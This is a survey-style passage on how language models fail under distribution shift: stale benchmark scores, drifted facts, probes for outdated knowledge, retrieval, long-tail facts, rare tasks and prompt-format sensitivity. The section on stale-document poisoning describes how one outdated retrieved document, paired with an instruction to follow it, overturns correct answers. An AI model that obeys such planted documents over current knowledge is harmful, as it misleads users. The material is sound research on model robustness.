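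Deployed models are trained on text from multiple years, so Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on everything up to a cutoff with models trained only on the last five years. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's general web text and biomedical text better, but showed no clear difference on scientific papers. The researchers recommend sampling old data less often rather than discarding it.

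### Scores go out of date too

A benchmark score often pools questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested how well such a score predicts a model's performance in the following year. They ran 19 open models (counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two) on 12 timestamped datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. They predicted the score for each target year using only earlier years.

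Forecasts based on the average of all past years were off by 0.0308 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best forecasting method was off by 0.0194. Using only the latest year's score gave an error of 0.0200, which is a third lower than the average's error but only by about one percentage point. This reduction was much larger for LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, where the error in predicting the next month fell from 0.155 to 0.085.

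A difference of one point can matter when someone is choosing between models with similar scores. In one task, assigning scientific papers to categories by title, choosing by the pooled average led to Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of them. Results from before Qwen overtook Llama outweighed the newer ones in the average. With monthly data, the latest score predicted performance better than the pooled average, but choosing by it led to the best model less often, because most of the improvement was in errors that all the models shared.

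A model's accuracy can vary with the date of a text even when the text is older than the model. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, on answering questions about news articles and on identifying which paper a scientific passage cites. Both versions did better on more recent news and worse on more recent science. The news articles all date from 2007 to 2020, so the training cutoff doesn't explain the improvement. Later events may have more coverage on the web, or the later questions may be easier. If newer papers have longer reference lists, that alone would lower the citation score, because the model chooses among all the works that a paper cites.

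Scores thus become outdated because new test data differs from old test data, whatever the model trained on. A decline in scores over time on a benchmark with dated items is weak evidence that the model itself is outdated, unless a comparison such as L(t, t) controls for the difficulty of each year's data.

Benchmark reference answers also go out of date. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked the reference answers in a collection of questions about fast-changing facts. In 76% of the annotation errors it found, the true answer had changed since the reference answer was written. A model that gives the current answer to such a question is marked wrong. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, reports that 2.3% of the legal citations in its predecessor were out of date after two years, including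 the provision on the age of marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act had amended.

### What decides how fast a task ages

Performance on some tasks hardly declines over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of network on all data up to a given year and tested them on later years. They define decay as performance on the last training period minus average performance on later periods.

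One task was to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. Most families of models lost 2.7 to 3.4 points, from a starting level of 97 to 98. Another task was to tell male from female pupils in American school yearbook photographs taken between 1905 and 2013. Models lost 7 to 14 points on this task, and the most accurate networks lost the most, falling from about 93% to 79%. These networks had learned to rely on fine local detail, which Holzinger and Colletti argue is tied to its period, as hairstyles and clothing are.

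The two ranges are not strictly comparable, since the first is in points of AUROC (averaged over the categories) and the second in points of accuracy. Every text model in the study was built on a frozen language encoder, mostly RoBERTa from 2019, and only the layers on top were trained on the dated papers. A model "trained up to 2005" therefore used an encoder that had already learned the vocabulary of later years. Holzinger and Colletti give this as a reason for the small decay on papers, and it makes the result weak evidence of how models handle truly unseen text.

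How finely the categories are divided also matters. Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark, found a drop of about 20% on a related task that has 172 categories instead of seven and gives the model only the paper's title. A paper on prime numbers would be classed as mathematics in any decade, but its exact subfield may depend on newer terms and changing conventions.

Together with the results on names and numbers, this suggests that a model's performance on a task declines faster after its cutoff when the facts the task depends on change faster. Broad topics change slowly, office holders change every few years, and software documentation can change in a week. Model size and months since the cutoff are little help in predicting the decline without knowing which of these the task requires.

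### Facts with dates attached

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define a fact so that its date is part of it. A fact φ = (e, r) consists of an entity e and a relation r, such as Pennsylvania and "head of government". Its history is a list of holders hᵢ, each with a start and an end date. The correct answer at time t, written a*(φ, t), is the holder whose interval contains t. If a model θ has its cutoff at τ, the fact has drifted for that model when

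a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, now).

Llama-2-7B-Chat has a cutoff of September 2022. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania then, so the correct answer at the cutoff, a*(φ, τ), is Wolf. Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023 and was still governor in April 2026, when Elbadry and colleagues recorded the facts, so the current answer, a*(φ, now), is Shapiro. The fact has drifted because the two answers differ. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answered "Wolf", which would be correct for 2021.

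The definition compares only two dates, so it can miss changes in between. Under it, the US presidency had not drifted by April 2026 for a model whose data ended in 2020, because Donald Trump held the office on both dates, even though the model's training data would not cover Joe Biden's term.

"Who governs Pennsylvania?" is a case of concept shift because the correct answer changes over time. The answer to "Who governed Pennsylvania in March 2024?" never changes, but the model lacks the fact. Both failures come from missing information, and neither is evidence of the model's goals.

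### Detecting outdated knowledge inside a model

It would help if a model signalled that an answer might be out of date. Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a signal in the internal activations of six small open models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations as it begins its answer, to distinguish facts that had changed from those that had not.

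The probe's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95 (guessing scores 0.5). Existing methods, which use the model's uncertainty or probes trained for truthfulness, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the design of these methods prevents them from detecting drift, because the direction of drift in the activations is nearly orthogonal to those of correctness and uncertainty.

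Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so higher entropy means less confidence. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented names. But the entropies of stale and correct answers overlapped. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of the stale answers, and 31% of the stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

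A model can't contain information about an election held after its training, so the probe must be detecting something that tends to accompany change. This could be an office's short terms or, as Elbadry and colleagues favour, several past holders competing as possible answers. The probe could also use the gap between the year in the question and the training cutoff, so they limited the main test to questions about years after the cutoff.

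In a second experiment, two models received identical questions about facts that changed between their cutoffs. The probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The question alone can't explain this difference, but the year in the question is further past the earlier cutoff than the later one, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out that distance as an explanation.

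The models don't seem to use the signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. A developer could still use the signal to decide when a system should search.

### Drifting to the present

A model can also make the opposite error, giving today's answer to a question about the past. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* with ChronoScope, a set of about 1.47 million short chains of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first question in a chain specifies a date, and later ones often leave it out, as people do in conversation. For example, "In 2012, who was the UK Prime Minister?" is followed by "Who was the deputy prime minister at that time?"

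The drift rate is the share of answers that match the present-day fact, counting only turns where it differs from the historical one. When the models had to build on their own earlier answers, the rate was 21.5% for GPT-4, 25.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.4% for GPT-3.5. Replacing those earlier answers with correct ones lowered the rates only to 16–23%, so most of the drift does not come from earlier mistakes in the conversation.

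Atri and colleagues call drift to the present the dominant kind of error and suggest that it grows with scale. Their results support this only for the three commercial models. For the six open models, the drift rate was at most 1.3% when they built on their own answers, and they got most questions wrong in other ways. One of the six, DeepSeek-V3, is very large, so size alone can't explain the difference. The low rates may only mean that the open models didn't know the present-day answers, since a model can't drift to an answer it doesn't know. All nine models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

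Such errors happen because the model fails to keep track of which date applies. They are hardly distribution shift, since the historical facts come from before the cutoff, and in many cases the model can state them when the question repeats the date. A system that fixes outdated answers by always preferring the newest information would make these errors worse.

### Retrieval as the remedy

Retrieval is the usual way to supply facts that a model is missing. A system searches a collection of documents, or the web, and puts what it finds into the model's prompt. The model then only needs to read and copy, which even the small models of 2021 did well with new words.

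*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on German statutes, where the right answer depends on which version of a law applied on a given day. In one question, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email in February 2025, and the landlord replies that the objection needs a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right before 1 January 2025, but since then an email has been enough.

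The 115 post-cutoff questions depend on amendments like this one. Another 113 pre-amendment questions require an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before an amendment allowed it. The remaining 84 questions combine several provisions. The table shows how often a language model graded the legal outcome as fully correct. On a sample, its grades agreed well with a legal expert's.

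| Questions | Model | No tools | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Post-cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.4% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Pre-amendment | GPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Pre-amendment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Pre-amendment | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Without tools, the scores on post-cutoff questions overstate how well the models did, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes and guessing would get about half of those right. Neither model produced a fully correct line of reasoning, and GPT-5.1 never declined to answer. When the prompt included the right version of the statute, the same models reached the correct outcome more than 80% of the time, so they were able to apply the law but had been missing the text.

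Much of the system's accuracy depended on its date filter, which read the date from the question and limited the search to provisions in force on that day. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. On the post-cutoff questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between searching by similarity of text and searching through the statute's table of contents. The test conditions were favourable, because every question states its date and the system searched a curated collection of dated statutes. A real tenant may say "last spring" and ask about a law for which nobody has compiled the old versions.

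Web search was less reliable, and for GPT-5.2 it slightly lowered the score on pre-amendment questions. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones, while the difference was not significant in the other conditions. Prior and colleagues infer that the bias comes mainly from the search results, which tend to contain the current statute, rather than from the models' own knowledge.

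### When the right document is not enough

A model can get the answer wrong even when a search engine finds the right page. Hu and colleagues gave 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, but the weakest models gained only a few points. Scores are low partly because the writers of the hardest questions kept revising them until leading models failed.

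To find the cause of the remaining errors, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had returned the needed evidence. They then reran the model with that evidence alone, and again with the other search results added. For the two best systems, most failures came after retrieval. The model often had the right page and could answer from it alone, but went wrong when other pages contradicted it.

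A controlled test with fixed documents showed which kinds of pages reduce accuracy most. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when given only the right evidence. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mix of outdated and merely related pages lowered it to 55.6%. Adding old claims under new dates and invented claims lowered it to 43.1% with the sources visible and 34.0% with them hidden. Outdated pages are therefore easier to handle when their dates are correct, because the model can trust the newest page. Asking the model to judge each page before answering raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, so it could distinguish good evidence from bad better than it did unprompted.

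The seemingly reassuring result for outdated pages came from tests that always included the current page too. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) removed the current page in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice had reversed. In 2024, for instance, the US Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for forty years. They first asked models each question without documents. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with one genuine but outdated document, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

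With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust the document, this happened in 30% of cases for a small Llama model and 37% for a small Qwen model. With an instruction to follow the document, the rates were 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a far stronger model. That result partly reflects instruction-following, because the study's standard prompt described the document as "most current" and instructed the model to follow it over prior knowledge. But many real systems include similar instructions because their designers assume that retrieved text is newer than the model.

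That assumption fails without warning. Here the model's own knowledge was up to date and the retrieved page was not, so retrieval introduced the kind of error it is meant to prevent. The reverse problem occurs when a model with a search tool answers from outdated knowledge without searching. The entropy results of Elbadry and colleagues suggest that many stale answers will get through if the system searches only when the model seems uncertain. For questions about officeholders, prices, laws and software versions, searching every time is probably safer.

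Telling the model the date helps little on its own. Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models on 50 reversals, showing them the same old document with a current date from before or after the advice changed. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also said when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. The smaller models improved less. So the large models could apply an expiry date but could not infer one from the document's age, which is reasonable because a ten-year-old page may still be correct.

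Ranking newer documents higher is therefore only a partial fix. In tests on medicine and law, it reduced these induced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. A statute database can record the day a provision stopped applying, but most web pages carry no such date because their writers could not know when the advice would change.

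## Rare facts and improbable answers

A model can't know facts newer than its cutoff, but it can also fail on facts that appear only a few times in its training data. Such facts belong to the long tail, the many facts, words and tasks that each appear only rarely in that data. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the frequencies of facts on the web as roughly a power law, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

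In a hypothetical corpus with a million distinct facts, suppose the r-th most common fact appears 1,000,000/r times. The most common fact appears a million times, the 100,000th appears ten times, and the last appears once. The top 100,000 facts account for 84% of all mentions, leaving 16% for the other 900,000.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about the common group correctly and 20% of questions about the rare group. If people ask about each fact as often as the corpus mentions it, there is no distribution shift, and the model's accuracy is 0.84 × 95% + 0.16 × 20% = 83%. That looks respectable, but the model is wrong four times out of five on the rare group, which contains nine-tenths of all facts.

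Now give the same model to local historians, 60% of whose questions are about the rare group. Its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. In general,

accuracy = Σ_g π_g a_g,

where π_g is the share of questions from group g and a_g is the accuracy on that group. Only the shares π_g have changed. This is a mild form of covariate shift, usually called subpopulation shift.

Rare questions together make up 16% of what people ask even before the historians arrive, so it would be odd to call them OOD as a group, though each one could count as OOD under a probability threshold.

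### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of rarity on models whose training data was public. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

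The count of matching documents is rough. In a check of 300 questions, each with one matching document, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

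Rare questions do not appear to be inherently harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. To test whether the documents themselves affect accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document that matched any of 100 questions from each range of document counts, and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but changed little on those with few, where both models did badly. The experiment shows that the documents matter for common facts but leaves open how much each extra mention helps with a rare one.

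Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people (their introduction gives 10¹⁵). The line fits the data closely but extends several orders of magnitude past the largest model tested, so the estimate is better treated as a sign of slow progress than as a forecast. Adding more web text did not look promising either, because mostly the same facts were common in each of the collections they compared.

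Supplying the documents worked much better. With the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. An ordinary search over Wikipedia also helped most on rare facts, though it found the right passage a little less often for them.

### Missing facts and facts that a model fails to recall

A few mentions can be too few for several reasons. Badhe and colleagues trace losses to every stage of a model's life:

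- In pretraining, a rare fact produces few updates to the parameters, and later updates from common text can overwrite them.
- Tokenisers split rare names into many pieces, and a network that stores more features than it has dimensions makes the rare ones overlap most.
- Post-training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions.
- When a system generates text, common sampling methods discard improbable tokens, which may include the right one.

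Models also confuse rare facts with popular ones, as *RPDR* (2026) notes, so the mistake is often a plausible answer about something better known.

The stages call for different remedies. A larger model may store more facts, but that won't help if the model already has the fact and fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate failures to store a fact from failures to produce it. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in the order of the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

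For Gemini 3 Pro, the results by popularity of the Wikipedia page were as follows.

| | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts known without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reasoning before answering narrowed the second gap from about 21 points to 12.5, even though questions such as where a band first played don't require reasoning. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

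Reasoning can also mislead a model. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that a model's final answer is more likely to be false when it invents facts while reasoning. Reinforcement learning may help, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that it can improve models' recall of stored facts.

Even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent by the standards of the web, so these results don't show that missing knowledge is nearly a solved problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests rarer facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Its questions fall into seven tiers of increasing obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly on average over the tiers, but 67.4% in the sixth. The strongest models answered only about 22–28% correctly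 in the seventh, and some of those correct answers were guesses.

Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Among models of the same size, newer ones did no better than older ones, although they had improved greatly on tests of reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a shorter way to do a calculation, but has to store the year a museum opened because it can't derive it. Reasoning added only 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains in the middle tiers and none in the seventh. That fits the findings of Calderon and colleagues, because reasoning can't retrieve a fact that a model never stored.

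The trend with size is partly built into the test. Li sorted questions into tiers by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and discarded questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. "I don't know" also scores no better than a wrong answer, which lowers the results of cautious models. Neither choice obviously explains why newer models of the same size did no better.

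Tools have narrowed the gap far more than reasoning has, at least for questions whose answers are easy to find. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 out of 100 without tools, while models with tools got nearly perfect scores.

### Rare tasks and rare answers

A model can fail to decode a cipher even when it knows every fact it needs. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 2, and the method works on any message, sensible or not.

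In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still find some of these cases harder, because pretraining rewards them for predicting likely text. They distinguished the probability of the task from the probability of the correct output. Decoding text whose letters have been shifted by 2 places is a rare task, and rot-13, which shifts them by 13, is about 60 times as common on the web. A scrambled sentence is a rare output, whatever the task. In both cases, unlike with a rare fact, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer.

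The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of equally simple problems. The counting result comes from Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

| What differs | Common case | Rare case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Undo a shift of 3 | Undo a shift of 2 | 76% and 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76% and 3% |
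| Task | Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% and 32% |
| Output | Undo rot-13, giving a likely sentence | Undo rot-13, giving an unlikely word sequence | 51% and 13% |
| Output | Reverse a word list into a likely sentence | Reverse it into an unlikely sequence | 97% and 53% |
| Output | Count 30 letters | Count 29 letters | 97% and 17% |

Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions. This suggests that it had trouble with reverse alphabetical order because that order is rare, not because sorting backwards is harder.

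McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of output probability with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should settle the matter, because only one message produces a given ciphertext. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to near misses, and then the second factor counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds the ciphertext 50 times more compatible with "a bridge of their owl" than with "a bridge of their own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable in that place, the model will favour "own" by 20 to 1. GPT-4 made exactly this substitution. It also turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". When it could hardly read the cipher at all, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models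 actually compute the two factors.)

The same tendency helps a model correct typing errors, but it is dangerous when someone needs an unusual name or dose copied exactly, because the wrong answer looks more natural than the right one.

### How much reasoning has narrowed these gaps

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained specifically to reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For instance, o1 joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9%. But output probability still had a large effect. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

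High scores can hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy was nearly equal on first-letter and second-letter acronyms, but it generated many more reasoning tokens for the second-letter ones, so part of the accuracy gap had become a difference in token use.

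Later measurements are consistent with this, though few test output probability directly. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o's decoding accuracy stayed constant from letter to letter only for English text with a shift of 3, which suggests that it had memorised that cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that giving a model written instructions for a task helped most with uncommon shifts. The instructions may have prompted the models to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. If so, the models already had this ability but did not use it reliably.

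The problem is close to solved for simple counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning.

Language models still have difficulty copying long, almost regular strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on 1,000-letter strings, made by repeating a short pattern of a's and b's and then flipping a few letters at random. Copying needs no knowledge, but each flipped letter is an improbable continuation of the pattern, like the "owl" in the cipher. Gemini ran with little reasoning and Qwen with none, so the test is weaker evidence of what those two could do with more reasoning or by writing a line of code.

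### Is this only a shortage of examples?

A statistician could object that calling all of this distribution shift adds nothing, because any learner makes more errors where it has fewer examples.

The objection is mostly right about rare facts. In the invented corpus, the model failed on the rare group before the distribution shifted. The shift came only when the historians used the model, and it explains why the 83% average was misleading for them, but not why the model lacked the facts. Scarcity also explains much of the difference between common and rare tasks.

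It explains rare outputs less completely. A model trained on many rot-13 examples can still write "own" for "owl", because it favors likely English text over what the letters decode to. More training on the cipher would weaken this effect, but so would reasoning or running a program, neither of which adds training examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues more generally that some errors follow from fitting a model to the distribution of text, even if the training text contains no errors.

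Defenders of the topic's place in AI safety reply differently, arguing that failures on rare cases affect some people more than others. Badhe and colleagues divide the tail into languages and dialects, cultures and places, specialist fields, and periods of time. They cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's signs and symptoms. They also cite work finding that models are more likely to produce unsafe content and to stop following instructions in languages with little training data. This goes beyond missing facts, because users of those languages get weaker safeguards.

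An average can hide such differences, including geographic ones. On *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. This hardly affects the overall score because 78% of the questions concern North America. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) asked models to reconstruct routes, and the difference between results for Africa and North America reached 50% for some models.

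Region is only a rough proxy for rarity, however. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average, yet on *ListQA* most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States. The sample was small, and its Wikipedia articles may cover well-known subjects. Counting mentions directly is also imperfect when a model's training data is secret, because the count has to come from another corpus, so *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) treats its results on rarity only as associations.

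The reply is a good argument that these failures matter for safety, but not that they are a new kind of shift. The failures also don't suggest that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, since a model that mixes up two villages in Malawi lacks information or fails to recall it. In practice, developers should report accuracy separately for the groups who will use a system, because nobody can recover each group's accuracy, a_g, from a single average.

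Remedies such as reasoning and web search can also serve the same people less well. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) finds that models need more computation at inference for underrepresented cultures, so reasoning may close a gap in accuracy but make answers slower and more expensive. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models with web search use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

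## Sensitivity to the wording and format of prompts

A model can know a fact, or be able to do a task, and still fail because of how someone typed the request. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's performance when a prompt's wording or layout changes and its meaning does not. Suppose someone wants a model to read a short passage and decide which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. Here are two layouts for the prompt:

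- "passage:[text]", then on a new line "answer:"
- "passage [text]", then on a new line "answer"

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a prompt that differed by two colons. One of Meta's Llama 2 models had an accuracy of 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them.

Any such result depends on what counts as preserving the meaning. Sclar and colleagues use a strict rule that lets separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering change, but not the words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows any change that keeps the correct answer the same and leaves everything needed to reach it in the prompt. This looser rule permits typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant additions, which are closer to what users do, but the altered questions then need checking. GPT-5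 checked 2,400 of them and flagged five as having lost something essential, for instance because the phrase "greater than" had been split up.

Prompt formatting resembles the spurious features of image classifiers, such as hospital-specific cues in chest X-rays, because the output depends on something irrelevant to the right answer. But the hospital cues predicted diagnoses in training, while a colon after "passage" doesn't help predict the answer, since every question in the test has the same colon. The user also adds the colon and can remove it.

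### Searching the space of formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. A field consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for the text, and another string, such as a line break, joins the fields together. Lists of options add a numbering style, such as (A) or II. Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them from the same descriptors. For equivalent formats p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and an accuracy measure m, the sensitivity of a model is its spread:

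spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls, so the FormatSpread tool uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose which formats to test. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get most of the trials, but uncertain ones still get some. Half the budget goes to finding the best format this way and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 calls, the method came within one point of the true spread between them on average, while dividing the calls equally among the formats came within four.

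The tests covered 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The full search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, where the median was 17.1. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56.2. Substantial spreads remained with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. The medians are a better guide to ordinary use than the extreme figures that made the paper famous, though even they compare the best format with the worst. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

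No format was good for every model. When one format did worse than another on one model, it also did worse on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version, the figure was just 61%. These results count against the idea that formats do badly mainly because they are rare on the web. If that were so, the same formats should mostly do badly across models trained on similar web text.

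### Why one format is not enough for a comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 70% with colons and 60% without, and model B scores 62% with colons and 68% without. A paper that uses colons will report that A is eight points better, and a paper that omits them will report that B is, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one prompt format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significance test only checks whether a lead would hold on more questions of the same kind in the same format, so a larger test set doesn't show whether it would hold in another format.

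Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of performance across plausible formats. They make an exception for people building a product around one fixed prompt, who only need a format that works well enough with their model.

### The objection that the scoring is at fault

Many benchmarks score a model without judging whether its written answer is right. Some take the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Others search the output for an exact pattern, so a search for "(B)" may reject "The answer is B". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from these scoring methods.

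The example with the colons supports them. The figures of 4.3% and 82.6% come from comparing option probabilities. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, well above 4.3%, so the colons seem to have pushed the probabilities towards wrong options rather than leaving the model unable to tell. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, the layout with colons scored higher, at 61.2% compared with 33.2%.

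Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each, and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the reference. When they instead scored Gemma-2-9B by option probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

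I take this to settle the matter for the most dramatic spreads on that kind of test.

The choice of template still has smaller effects after the scoring is corrected. For the same four models, the rank correlation with the judge was 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, but 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Whether an individual answer was right also depended on the template. Human raters read the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The twelve answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA.

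Hua and colleagues take these agreement rates as a sign that templates hardly matter, which is fair for a typical user. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the outcome, all twelve would agree about 73% of the time. But on more than a quarter of the questions, at least one ordinary rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and these changes cancel out in an average. Random sampling can't explain them, because the models always chose their most probable next token. On GPQA, a small model such as Gemma-2 is probably guessing at many questions, so rewording can easily change its answers.

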